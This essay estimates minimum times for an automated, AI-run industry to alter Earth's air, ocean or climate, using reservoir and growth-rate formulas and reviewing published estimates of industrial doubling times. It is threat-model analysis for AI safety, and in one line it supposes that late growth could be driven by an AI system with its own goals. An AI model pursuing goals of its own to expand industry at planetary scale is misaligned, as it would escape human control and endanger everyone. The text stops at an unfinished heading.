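# How Quickly an AI-Run Industry Could Change Earth's Atmosphere and Climate: The Physical Limits

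## How reservoirs, fluxes and growth rates set a minimum time

An industry, whether run by people or AI, can change a planet's air, ocean or climate only as fast as it can move matter and energy. Earth has about five million billion tonnes of air and some 270 times as much seawater. Geochemists and climate scientists describe such a system in terms of reservoirs and fluxes. A reservoir is the total amount of something the Earth system holds, such as the oxygen in the air or the heat in the ocean. A flux is the rate at which matter or energy enters or leaves a reservoir. Dividing a reservoir by a flux gives the minimum time a process working at that flux would need to fill or empty the reservoir.

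The minimum time matters for AI safety because some accounts of rapid AI progress end with a physically altered planet. In one of the best-known warnings, which predates modern AI, the engineer Eric Drexler wrote in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that self-copying machines could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Freitas (2000) quoted that line in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* and made what he presented as a first attempt to quantify the danger. Because such a claim gives a time in days, anyone can check it against the size of the reservoir and the power available.

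### What "fast takeoff" means

In debates about AI, "takeoff" is the passage from AI that roughly matches human ability to AI that far exceeds it. In Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days and a slow one decades to centuries. Later writers use the word more loosely. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* describes the classic fast view, in which AI that can do all of AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months and then needs only days, weeks or months to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. Fast takeoff is therefore best understood as a rise from roughly human-level AI to far greater capability within days to months. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy starts earlier, measuring the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020,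 to AI that could automate all of them.

These definitions concern capability, not physical quantities such as tonnes or joules. An AI system might design a better smelter in an afternoon, but the factories that exist that day would still have to build the first ones. Even in the fast view described in Planned Obsolescence, physical technology hardly improves while software advances rapidly. The speed of a takeoff therefore affects the speed of planetary change only where better designs allow industry to grow faster, so a great deal depends on how much faster it grows and what stops that growth.

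### Floors, engineering bounds and assumptions

Estimates of minimum times mix three sorts of limit, which deserve very different degrees of trust.

A thermodynamic floor is the least energy a physical or chemical change can take, however good the technology. For a material made from substances in the Earth's crust and air, the floor is the Gibbs free energy of synthesis. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, an essay on energy supply in a fully automated economy, calculates it for 123 materials. Most of the floors are between a few megajoules and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram. (A one-kilowatt heater uses a megajoule in about 17 minutes.) The floor for aluminium is 29 megajoules per kilogram.

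An engineering bound is a limit set by known materials and processes, and it loosens or tightens as technology changes. Industry today uses about 76 megajoules to make a kilogram of aluminium, counting the fuel burned to generate the electricity. Much of the gap between this figure and the thermodynamic minimum comes from counting that fuel. Without it, the best iron and aluminium plants use within about a factor of two of the minimum, and decades of effort have barely changed that ratio. For copper, the minimum is below zero, because the sulfur in the ore releases more energy as it oxidises than the metal takes up. But this minimum leaves out the energy used in mining, and miners must work through roughly 200 tonnes of rock for every tonne of copper.

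A scenario assumption is something the scenario's writer chooses, such as how large the machine industry is at the start, how quickly it doubles, or whether anyone interferes with it. Freitas's best-known result assumes machines that use about 100 megajoules to transform each kilogram of material, a figure based on designs he considered foreseeable in 2000. It may be a sensible choice, but it depends on the design, unlike the 29 megajoules for aluminium.

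The distinction matters because a floor can yield a minimum time without any assumption about growth. Suppose that machines must turn 10¹⁸ kilograms of raw matter into materials, and that each kilogram requires at least 10 megajoules. The job then takes at least 10²⁵ joules. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, so supplying that energy would take 2.6 years even if the machines used all of it. A scenario in which machines running on Earth's sunlight finish the job in a week is therefore impossible, however advanced the machines are and however many exist at the start. Nuclear power would avoid this limit, but it would add heat to the planet beyond what sunlight supplies. By contrast, a minimum time that assumes the machines double every two weeks is only as reliable as the reasons for expecting that doubling time.

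### The sizes involved

The masses of the air and the ocean come from a table of Earth data in a textbook by Macmillan. For oxygen, Freitas gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ kilograms. Oxygen makes up 21% of the molecules in air but 23% of its mass, which puts the better figure nearer 1.2 × 10¹⁸. The carbon figure follows from the concentration of carbon dioxide, which the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts at 427.7 parts per million. (Freitas's own table has 5.2 × 10¹⁴ kilograms of carbon in the air, which is too low even for the 362 parts per million of his day.)

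In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2025) calculate absorbed sunlight using the standard energy balance. They divide the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere by four, because Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc that intercepts the light, and subtract the 30% that the planet reflects. That leaves about 238 watts for each of Earth's 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts human energy use in 2025 at a little over 600 exajoules. The extraction figure is from the International Resource Panel's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* (2024) and covers everything from gravel and ores to crops and fuels.

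| Quantity | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the atmosphere | 5.1 × 10¹⁸ kg | Macmillan |
| Oxygen in the atmosphere | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kg | 23% of the mass of air |
| Carbon in the atmosphere | 9.1 × 10¹⁴ kg | CO₂ concentration from the Global Carbon Project |
| Mass of the ocean | 1.4 × 10²¹ kg | Macmillan |
| Heat capacity of the ocean | 5.6 × 10²⁴ joules per °C | ocean mass × about 4,000 joules per kg per °C |
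| Sunlight absorbed by Earth | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts | energy balance in Balbi and Lingam |
| Human energy use | 1.9 × 10¹³ watts (about 19 terawatts) | Energy Institute, for 2025 |
| Material extraction | 1.06 × 10¹⁴ kg a year | International Resource Panel |

Earth absorbs about 6,400 times as much power from the Sun as people use. The oxygen in the air weighs as much as 11,000 years of everything humanity digs, pumps and harvests, while the carbon in the air weighs less than nine years' worth. That difference largely explains why people have raised atmospheric carbon dioxide 54% above its pre-industrial level, by the Global Carbon Project's figures, but have barely changed the stock of oxygen.

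### Two formulas for the minimum time

Take a reservoir of mass M and an industry that processes it at a flux F. If the flux stays constant, the time is

t = M / F

The same division works for heat, with joules in place of kilograms and watts in place of kilograms a year. If all the energy people now use went into the ocean and stayed there, warming the whole ocean by one degree would take about 9,300 years.

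An industry whose machines build more machines does not keep a constant flux. Suppose that its flux starts at F₀ and grows exponentially at rate r, so that after a time t it has reached F₀eʳᵗ. Adding up the flux from the start until time t gives the total amount processed, (F₀/r)(eʳᵗ − 1). Setting that total equal to M and solving for t gives

t = (1/r) ln(1 + rM/F₀)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The rate r equals 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the doubling time, which is the time an industry or its output takes to double in size. When growth is very slow, the second formula reduces to the first.

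If M is 10¹⁸ kilograms, a little less than the oxygen in the air, and F₀ is 10¹⁴ kilograms a year, about what humanity extracts today, the job takes 10,000 years at constant flux. If the flux doubles every year, r is 0.693 per year, rM/F₀ is about 6,900, and the time falls to 12.8 years. If the flux doubles every two weeks, r is about 18 per year and the time is about 8 months. Both doubling times are round numbers within the range that researchers have published. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates a doubling time of roughly a year for a fully automated economy using existing methods. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) gives days or weeks as the fastest conceivable doubling time. Extraction rose from 30 to 106 billion tonnes between 1970 and the mid-2020s, doubling about every 30 years. At that pace the job would take about 230 years.

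At constant flux, a reservoir ten times larger takes ten times as long to process, or 100,000 years. Under exponential growth, the time depends on the logarithm of the reservoir's size, so the larger reservoir takes only about 3.3 more doublings (2^3.3 ≈ 10). That means 16 years instead of 13 if the industry doubles every year, or about seven more weeks if it doubles every two weeks. The added time is small because the industry processes about as much in each doubling period as in all the earlier ones together. A vast reservoir therefore offers much less protection than its size suggests, as long as growth continues.

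The starting size matters just as little. An AI system that began with a thousandth of the world's industrial throughput would need about ten more doublings than one that began with all of it, which would take ten years in the slower case and twenty weeks in the faster. The same is true of Balbi and Lingam's estimates of how long a civilisation with growing energy use could keep its planet habitable. Cutting the waste heat per unit of energy tenfold changes their timescales only modestly, because the timescales depend logarithmically on everything except the growth rate.

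### Where growth meets a ceiling

The formula is incomplete because it puts no upper limit on the flux. In the example with yearly doubling, the industry is processing material at about 6,900 times humanity's current extraction rate when it finishes. With two-week doubling, it reaches roughly 180,000 times the current rate. At today's overall ratio of energy use to extraction, about 6 megajoules per kilogram, the slower industry would end up using a little more energy than Earth absorbs from sunlight, and the faster one would use nearly thirty times what Earth absorbs.

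So the growing flux runs into a ceiling, which may be called C. The industry grows until its flux reaches C and then carries on at that rate. While it is growing it processes (C − F₀)/r, and whatever remains of the reservoir it has to process at constant flux:

t = (1/r) ln(C/F₀) + [M − (C − F₀)/r] / C

Published estimates of the energy ceiling differ by a factor of about ten. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold, which is generous because it would take nearly half of all the sunlight the planet absorbs. The thin, short-lived solar panels in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* would deliver about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts if they covered all the land on Earth, or about 300 times present energy use. Land makes up only 29% of the surface, and even under test conditions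 the panels turn only about a quarter of the light that hits them into electricity, which helps explain the lower estimate.

With both ceilings, and with energy per kilogram held at today's ratio, the example comes out as follows.

| Growth of the flux | 10¹⁸ kg, no ceiling | 10¹⁹ kg, no ceiling | 10¹⁸ kg, ceiling at 3,000 times today | 10¹⁸ kg, ceiling at 300 times today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 years | 100,000 years | 10,000 years | 10,000 years |
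| Doubling every year | 13 years | 16 years | 13 years | 40 years |
| Doubling every two weeks | 8 months | 10 months | 3.7 years | 34 years |

Under the generous ceiling, the faster industry stops growing after five months and then runs at its maximum rate for more than three years. Under the lower ceiling, an industry that doubles 26 times as often finishes only about six years sooner. A ceiling also makes reservoir size matter more. With two-week doubling and a ceiling of 3,000 times today's flux, a reservoir of 10¹⁹ kilograms takes 34 years, compared with 10 months if there were no ceiling. Growth rate therefore matters more than reservoir size only until the industry reaches its ceiling, which happens early for the largest reservoirs.

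These figures could shift a good deal. The ratio of 6 megajoules per kilogram is crude because it attributes the energy people use for heating and driving to materials such as gravel and grain. A task that took a tenth as much energy per kilogram could run at ten times the flux under the same ceiling, so each route to planetary change needs its own energy figure. Materials can also run short before sunlight does. The solar design just mentioned would exhaust known reserves of caesium and iodine at around 100 terawatts, and of tin at around 1,000 terawatts, which is some 50 times today's energy use. These are engineering bounds, however, because iodine can come from seawater at a higher cost and designs without caesium should be possible.

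### Why a lower bound is not a forecast

A minimum time can only rule scenarios out. Suppose a scenario has machines processing 10¹⁸ kilograms within a month, but the minimum is 8 months even with two-week doubling and no ceiling. The scenario fails unless its author can defend still faster growth. A scenario that allows 20 years passes this test, but the processing might still take 200 years or never happen.

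The formulas' simplifications about growth all make the industry look faster than a real one would be. They assume that it grows at its top rate from the first day and puts its whole output into a single task. Real economies cannot do this. The United States, for example, makes too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery and raw metal, to switch at once to maximum growth, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*. Binder estimates that even with human-level AI, electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time and another two to double again. He also expects regulation and the slow spread of new technology to delay the process, but not to stop it. Any delay before growth begins adds directly to the minimum time. Four years of preparation would lengthen a 13-year minimum by about 30%, but would make an 8-month minimum seven times as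 long. Current growth is far slower than the formulas assume. Energy demand rose by 1.3% in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), and at that rate it would double in about 54 years.

A minimum time can be too long if M is set too high. Grave harm may come well before an industry has processed a whole reservoir. If 1% of the 10¹⁸ kilograms were enough, the time would fall from 13 years to 6 with yearly doubling, and from 8 months to 5 with two-week doubling. These reductions are much smaller than the hundredfold cut in M because, with steady doubling, time depends on the logarithm of M. A more serious error can arise because a small reservoir sometimes controls a large flow of energy. Carbon dioxide is less than a thousandth of the air by mass, yet it strongly affects how much heat escapes to space. Using the mass of the whole atmosphere to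 estimate the time needed to warm the planet would therefore give an answer thousands of times too long at constant flux. The right M is the smallest amount of matter or energy that an industry would have to handle to do the damage in question, and finding it requires studying the physics of each route separately.

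## How fast an automated industry could double

The formulas for the minimum time require a growth rate. The most detailed attempt to calculate one is *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a four-part 2026 series by Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). An industrial explosion is the rapid growth that follows once machines can build more machines without human labour. Binder estimates its speed from US government records of what each industry buys, owns and wears out.

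### From input-output tables to a growth rate

Those records are called input-output tables. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining go into each dollar's worth of metal. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945, as Binder recounts, he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Part 1 of the series uses the 2017 tables, which cover 398 industries, along with government figures on equipment and buildings.

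Each industry's output has to cover five uses, which can be written as one equation:

x = Ax + B(dx/dt) + Dx + c + e

Here x is a list of every industry's yearly output. The matrix A gives the goods that each industry uses up per dollar of output, B gives the equipment and buildings it needs, and D gives the yearly replacement of whatever wears out. Household consumption is c and exports are e. To find the fastest possible growth, Binder sets c and e to zero, so that everything left over becomes new capital. He then looks for a path on which all industries grow at the same rate r:

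(I − A − D)x = rBx

I is the identity matrix. Only one value of r allows every industry to have a positive output, and economists call it the von Neumann growth rate.

With a single industry, the equation simplifies to r = (1 − a − d)/b. Suppose a factory needs $0.80 of plant for every dollar of yearly output. It spends $0.40 on inputs and $0.10 on replacing worn-out equipment, and puts the remaining $0.50 into more plant. Its capacity then grows at 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63 per year, and doubles every 13 months. These numbers are invented, but the real tables give nearly the same growth rate for the US, 0.61 per year, if labour is free and plants keep their present hours.

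Actual growth is much slower because a new factory needs new workers, and workers can't be manufactured. Binder points out that people therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most investment only replaces worn-out capital.

### What slows the growth down

Labour would still cost money, since robots and computers would have to replace workers. In Part 1, Binder assumes that a mass-produced humanoid body costs $30,000. If it worked almost nonstop and replaced labour that costs $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. For computing power, he uses Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ operations per second are plausibly enough to match a human brain. By that estimate, a current eight-chip server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, would replace more than a hundred workers.

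Adding these costs lengthens the doubling time by less than a month if plants run around the clock. But that result depends on the costs staying low, and Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed to match a human brain spans four orders of magnitude. In Binder's table in Part 1, a tenfold rise in robot and chip costs cuts the growth rate by about 40%, which stretches the doubling time from 11 months to 18. This contradicts his later article, where he says such a rise "would not impact the growth rate significantly".

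Fast growth would also push miners into poorer deposits. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. This lowers a growth rate of 0.79 per year by only about 0.02, because metal mining uses little of the economy's capital.

Oil is a more serious problem, and running out of it would slow an automated economy considerably, though not stop it. People have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and building four times today's capital stock would largely exhaust the reserves. If producing oil and gas took five times as much equipment, the growth rate would drop from 0.79 to 0.58 per year. An economy could run on electricity instead, but at the costs projected for 2030 it would grow at 0.50 per year with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar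 panels and four-hour batteries. The solar figure is probably too high, because nights last longer than four hours. Binder puts the doubling time of an economy without fossil fuels closer to two years than one.

Construction also takes time. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. In an economy that doubles every ten months, materials that sit in an unfinished building for two years contribute nothing to more than two doublings. Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for structures.

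Finally, people would consume some of the output. Binder uses a standard economic model in which people weigh consuming now against consuming more later, and this roughly halves the growth rate. The table gives the doubling time in months as Part 1 adds each effect to the ones before it.

| Effect added | Plants keep present hours | Round-the-clock staffing | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
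| Free labour, all output reinvested | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Some output consumed | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Robots could work through the night but would still have to stop for repairs, so Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. It would then double in 9 to 14 months if it reinvested everything, which is why his headline estimate is roughly yearly doubling. The last row depends more on human choices than on engineering. Binder expects reinvestment to stay high because countries compete. If two countries start with equal output and a maximum growth rate of 0.8 per year, and one reinvests half as much as the other, after two years it will have less than half the other's output.

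The calculation's main strength is that it uses only production methods that already work at full scale, and other industrial countries' tables give similar results. Its main weakness is that it assumes industries can grow indefinitely using the same mix of inputs. The tables also group many products together, which can hide a single product that is hard to make in quantity.

### Several years to reach full speed

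An economy can double every year only if its mix of output is very different from today's. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17% of output, up from 1% today, and construction makes up almost 20%, up from 5%. The share of primary metals rises about elevenfold. Robots make up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates how long the change would take. Binder starts with a simple case in which investors divert a fraction f of the economy's yearly output into a separate, fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. If each dollar of yearly output requires k dollars of capital, the automated sector matches the old economy after

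t = (1/r) ln(1 + rk/f)

This formula has the same form as the one for emptying a reservoir, and the starting size again has little effect because it enters through a logarithm. Diverting 13% of output, about what the United States now invests in physical capital, doubles the economy in around five years. Diverting 0.1% still doubles it in around twelve.

His fuller model covers 71 industries and optimizes investment at every moment while keeping household consumption at its present level. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities grow most slowly, doubling in 2.4 years with plants running around the clock. Realistic construction delays extend that to about four years. If people save half the economy's output and the average delay is six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. If they save 30%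 and the delay is one year, the first doubling takes nearly seven years. Scrapping existing buildings and machines for parts would shorten the doubling time by a few months at most, because most of the country's $50 trillion in fixed assets is housing, shops and other property that people are using.

Part 2 leaves out two opposing effects. The first doubling could take longer because investors might hesitate at first and early robot-run building projects would probably go slowly. But the economy might also have shifted towards robots and heavy industry before full automation arrived, which would shorten the first doubling. Without evidence on which effect is larger, four years is a reasonable central figure for the first doubling with existing methods.

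### Doubling in months with known technology

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder redesigns production for an economy in which labour is cheap and capital is scarce, using only methods that have already existed. The change he trusts most is removing things that are there for human workers, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll systems. That alone brings the growth rate to 0.88 per year, a doubling time of about nine and a half months.

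The other changes are less certain. AI managers might bring average plants closer to the best ones. Manufacturers might build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine designed to last 30 years would soon be a negligible part of an economy that doubles every year. Industry might also return to older methods. Since 1947, American industry has saved labour by using more machinery for each unit of output, and the growth rate the economy could reach with free labour has more than halved. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little equipment might therefore suit robots better than a modern mill with five workers and a lot of equipment. Combining these effects, Binder estimates a central range for the growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or doubling times of four to eight months.

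Delays matter more at this speed. Suppose that capital can produce a times its own value each year, but each new machine starts work only after a delay L. The growth rate then satisfies

r = a e^(−rL)

Capital that reproduces its value ten times a year would double every 25 days with no delay. With a six-month delay, it would double about every three months, and making it twice as productive would only shorten that to 2.4 months. Better designs therefore soon bring little improvement unless builders also shorten the delay.

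### Energy payback time

Part 4 of the series goes beyond existing methods and allows for decades of further engineering. It examines how energy production limits the speed of growth. An energy system's energy payback time, T, is the time it needs to produce the energy it took to build. A system that puts its entire output into copying itself can grow at a rate of at most 1/T, so it needs at least 0.693T to double.

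This limit is currently tight for solar power. The input-output tables give solar electricity a payback time of 1.6 years, so an economy relying on it cannot double in less than 13 months. However, most of the material in today's panels is there to help them survive 25 years outdoors. Binder designs a system to last one year. Its panels are thin plastic films, like the sheeting farmers spread over fields, with two light-absorbing layers of perovskite, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. They weigh about 100 grams per square metre. Iron batteries supply power at night. They store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. Aluminium lines carry electricity 1,000 kilometres.

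Building this system takes about 0.9 megajoules for each watt it delivers on average. The system delivers that much energy in 0.9 million seconds, or about 10 days. The wiring, converters and towers account for nearly two-thirds of the energy needed to build it, and the panels for about a sixth. Making every material with the least energy thermodynamics allows would cut the 10 days to about three.

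Those 10 days leave out the factories. In a growing economy, a factory's energy cost falls on the goods it has made so far, and faster growth means that the average factory has been running for less time. Binder therefore writes the full payback time as T₀ + rS, where T₀ is the payback time without factories and S measures how much energy the factories embody and how slowly they earn it back. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, handles as much energy in 16 days of production as went into building it. Setting r equal to 1/(T₀ + rS) gives

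Sr² + T₀r = 1

With T₀ at 10.4 days and S at 154 square days, r is 0.054 per day, so the system doubles in 13 days at best. The time needed to process materials and build the factories raises that to 16 days. Using the power on site shortens the payback time by a larger factor than the doubling time.

| Solar design | Payback time without factories | Shortest doubling time with factories | With factories and delays |
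|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, daytime only | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, daytime only | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

The figures in the last column assume that materials move between sites without delay. When Binder allows up to twelve days for each step in the supply chain, the shortest doubling time is still between about ten days and a month.

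These results depend on some unproven hardware. The battery catalyst, for instance, would have to last a year, but researchers have shown it working for only hundreds of hours. Binder also relied on an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to size the lightest workable factory for each step and estimate how long it would take to build. Most of these factories need between a sixth as much capital as their present-day counterparts and the same amount, but the transport fleet needs only a nineteenth as much. If factories were as capital-heavy as today's, the doubling time would be 32 days before counting delays. The conclusion that solar energy could double in about a month is therefore fairly robust, but doubling in ten days would require nearly everything in the design to work.

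### The land-solar ceiling and the first shortages

The ceiling of 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 6 petawatts, for panels covering all of Earth's land assumes that every site is sunny and receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. The panels convert a quarter of that to electricity, and dust, heat and other losses take a fifth of the result, which leaves 40 watts for each of the 1.5 × 10¹⁴ square metres of land. The true ceiling would be lower, even if panels replaced every forest and farm, because much of the land is near the poles or under cloud.

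An industry that started at today's energy use would reach 6 petawatts after about 8.3 doublings. That would take about eight years if it doubled every year, or four and a half months if it doubled every 16 days. Materials would run short before then, and we can estimate roughly when by dividing known reserves by the amounts in Binder's design.

| Element | Needed for 6 petawatts (million tonnes) | Known reserves (million tonnes) | Power at which reserves run out |
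|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 18 | 0.19 at most | 60 terawatts |
| Iodine | 541 | 6.3 | 70 terawatts |
| Tin | 74 | 6 | 480 terawatts |
| Nickel | 1,546 | 140 | 540 terawatts |
| Copper | 5,269 | 980 | 1,100 terawatts |
| Iron | 164,000 | 87,000 | 3,200 terawatts |

Caesium and iodine would run short first, but both have possible workarounds. By Binder's own figures, known copper reserves would run out at less than a fifth of the 6-petawatt ceiling, and even all identified resources, 1.5 billion tonnes, would be gone by about 1.7 petawatts. Copper therefore deserves more attention than it gets in Part 4, where he writes that it would become a constraint only after panels had covered most of the land. Engineers could replace much of the copper with aluminium, with some penalty in size and weight, so a shortage is more likely to cause redesigns and delays than a firm stop.

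### Complex machinery and chips

Even if a solar power system could double in two weeks, the whole economy would not necessarily do the same. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but he offers no calculation for vehicles, robots or silicon chips, which need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. His tables suggest that in an economy already using some of the improvements from Part 3, making all energy free would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, cutting the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Doubling in weeks would require comparable improvements in every essential industry.

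Chipmaking may well be the slowest sector to expand, because chip factories take a long time to build and even longer to produce a high share of working chips. Replying to this objection under the username djbinder, Binder argued that chips make up a small part of the capital an automated economy would need, and that it could make up for long lead times by building more capacity. He conceded that he had not studied this in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector. He also said that if AI needed a thousand times as much computing as he assumes, the cost could slow growth a lot, though he expected the slowdown to pass quickly.

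His argument about size does not settle the question. If every robot needs a set number of chips, the number of working robots cannot double faster than the supply of chips, however little chips cost. In the long run, a growing economy could build enough chip factories. But in the first few years it would have to rely on existing ones, so a shortage seems most likely to lengthen the transition that Part 2 puts at about four years.

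### Davidson and Hadshar's estimate

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar starting speed by rougher methods in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*. They first calculated how long American manufacturing takes to produce value equal to its physical capital. In 2022 the sector added about $2.6 trillion of value using about $5.4 trillion of capital, which implies about two years. (Their note gives these figures in billions, apparently by mistake.) Davidson and Hadshar think that better management by AI could cut this time by a factor of two to four, while slow factory construction would lengthen it. They settle on an initial doubling time of roughly a year or less.

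Their second method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. A humanoid that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year would do so in five months. But that price is for a robot made in an existing factory. Building new factories quickly is expensive, which raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour then lowers it to about a year. One passage of their appendix gives "a few years" instead, which suggests the figure is rough. The first method is close to a simplified version of Binder's, and they credit him with suggesting it, so the agreement between the two works is weaker evidence than it looks.

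Davidson and Hadshar then let the growth rate rise, because costs tend to fall as an industry gains experience. They estimate that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it took three, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. Without a physical limit, infinitely many doublings would fit into six years.

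To set an end point for the growth, they estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10¹⁴ humanoids, about a billion times as many as manufacturers had built by 2025. Extending their experience curves to that number gives final doubling times ranging from a few days to less than a second. Doubling in under a second is absurd, so the method clearly can't be trusted that far out.

Much of the problem comes from the starting point. Humanoid robots could increase a billionfold because hardly any exist, but world energy use could grow only about 300-fold under the land-solar ceiling, or 3,000-fold under Forethought's higher ceiling. That is 8 to 12 doublings. If a one-year doubling time halves after every three doublings, it falls to about eight weeks at the lower ceiling and 25 days at the higher one. If it halves after every five, it is still nearly four months at the lower ceiling.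 Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that an industrial explosion has less room to accelerate if it begins closer to Earth's capacity, and that factories and infrastructure may improve more slowly than robots.

### What living things show

Davidson and Hadshar base Forethought's fastest conceivable doubling time, days or weeks, on how quickly animals multiply. A fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could therefore become about 200 in eight days, doubling roughly every day. Rats, which are stronger and more capable, can double their numbers in about six weeks in good conditions.

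Fruit flies show that physics allows complicated machines, complete with sensors, muscles and a brain, to copy themselves within days. But a fly begins with food made by other organisms, which contains both the energy and most of the complex molecules it needs. An industry that starts with rock, air and sunlight has to do that work itself. Flies also make nothing except more flies. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that self-copying machines might switch on command from multiplying to building other things, but they acknowledge that no one can program a fruit fly to do so.

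This objection applies only partly to algae, which live on sunlight and simple nutrients. Binder notes in Part 4 that the fastest double every couple of hours. But algae cannot generate electricity, hold up a large structure or send energy over long distances. He argues that even advanced nanotechnology would face the same storage and transmission constraints as his solar design if it had to do these things. He cannot rule out doubling times of several days if tiny machines could do all their work in place. Biology therefore supports a doubling time of days for machines that do little besides copy themselves. For an industry with smelters, power lines and chip factories, better estimates are the several months that Binder gets from known methods and the month or so that his solar calculation does not rule out.

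### Distant limits, demand and likelihood

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define explosive growth as a rise in world output of more than 30% a year. At 30%, output doubles in 2.6 years. In one of their models, which includes no technical progress, AI workers that cost $15,000 each produce explosive growth if the economy saves at least 20% of its output. Some critics argue that physical limits would stop such growth almost as soon as it began, but Erdil and Besiroglu reply that these critics seldom calculate how much growth the limits would allow.

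The energy ceilings support Erdil and Besiroglu's view of the early years. At 30% growth a year, energy use would take 22 years to rise 300-fold and about 30 years to rise 3,000-fold. If it doubled every year, it would reach those limits in 8 to 12 years. The limits would therefore not prevent an industrial explosion from starting, but they could end one on Earth fairly soon. Erdil and Besiroglu take other obstacles more seriously. They warn that regulation could hold growth back, as could shortages of inputs that are hard to accumulate quickly, such as land and energy, and they put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even.

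Demand for goods might also limit growth. Binder argues that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so demand could drive the first three or four doublings. Reaching the land-solar ceiling takes about eight, so the later growth would need some other motive, such as an arms race or an AI system with goals of its own.

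Tasks that resist automation could also limit growth, but it is unclear how soon. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. The freed workers would have to be able to learn the remaining jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu review economic models in which such tasks matter more, and growth stays limited even when automation is nearly complete, because output depends on whatever remains essential and hard to improve.

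None of these calculations gives the chance that an industrial explosion will happen. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Grilo (2026) notes that Binder shows such an explosion is possible but says "very little about its likelihood". Binder treats most economists' forecast of slow growth as, in effect, a forecast that full automation will not arrive, and accepts that it may be correct. Estimating a minimum time, however, requires only the fastest growth rate that survives scrutiny, even if such growth is unlikely.

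### Growth observed so far

AI computing capacity is already growing at rates like those in Binder's models. Korinek and McKelvey estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026) that raw AI computing capacity in the United States grew by more than 200% in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, it doubles in under eight months. Spending on it rose by more than 140% a year. They also find that quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year, but that figure includes rapid improvement in algorithms, which doesn't increase the amount of material or energy that industry can handle.

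Physical products have grown more slowly. According to Forethought, solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years during periods of high demand, while the most recent doubling in the world's stock of robots took six years. World energy demand would take more than half a century to double at its 2025 growth rate.

The fastest-growing of these industries are small compared with the economy that supplies them. AI companies can triple their computing capacity in a year because the rest of the world provides the steel, electricity, construction crews and money. An industry that has become most of the economy has to supply all of that itself, and Binder's growth rates describe an industry in that position. Rapid growth in AI chips is therefore poor evidence that the whole economy could grow as fast, though it is good evidence that manufacturers can expand one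 sector quickly.

Robots will provide a more direct test. In Part 2, the robot population passes 20 million around the fourth year after full automation. Manufacturers had built fewer than 100,000 humanoids by 2025, so reaching 20 million from there in four years would mean doubling about every six months. Epoch AI, a research group whose work Binder uses as a check, found doubling times of 10 to 16 months for mature kinds of robot. It thought factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged.

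## Waste heat and the temperature of the surface

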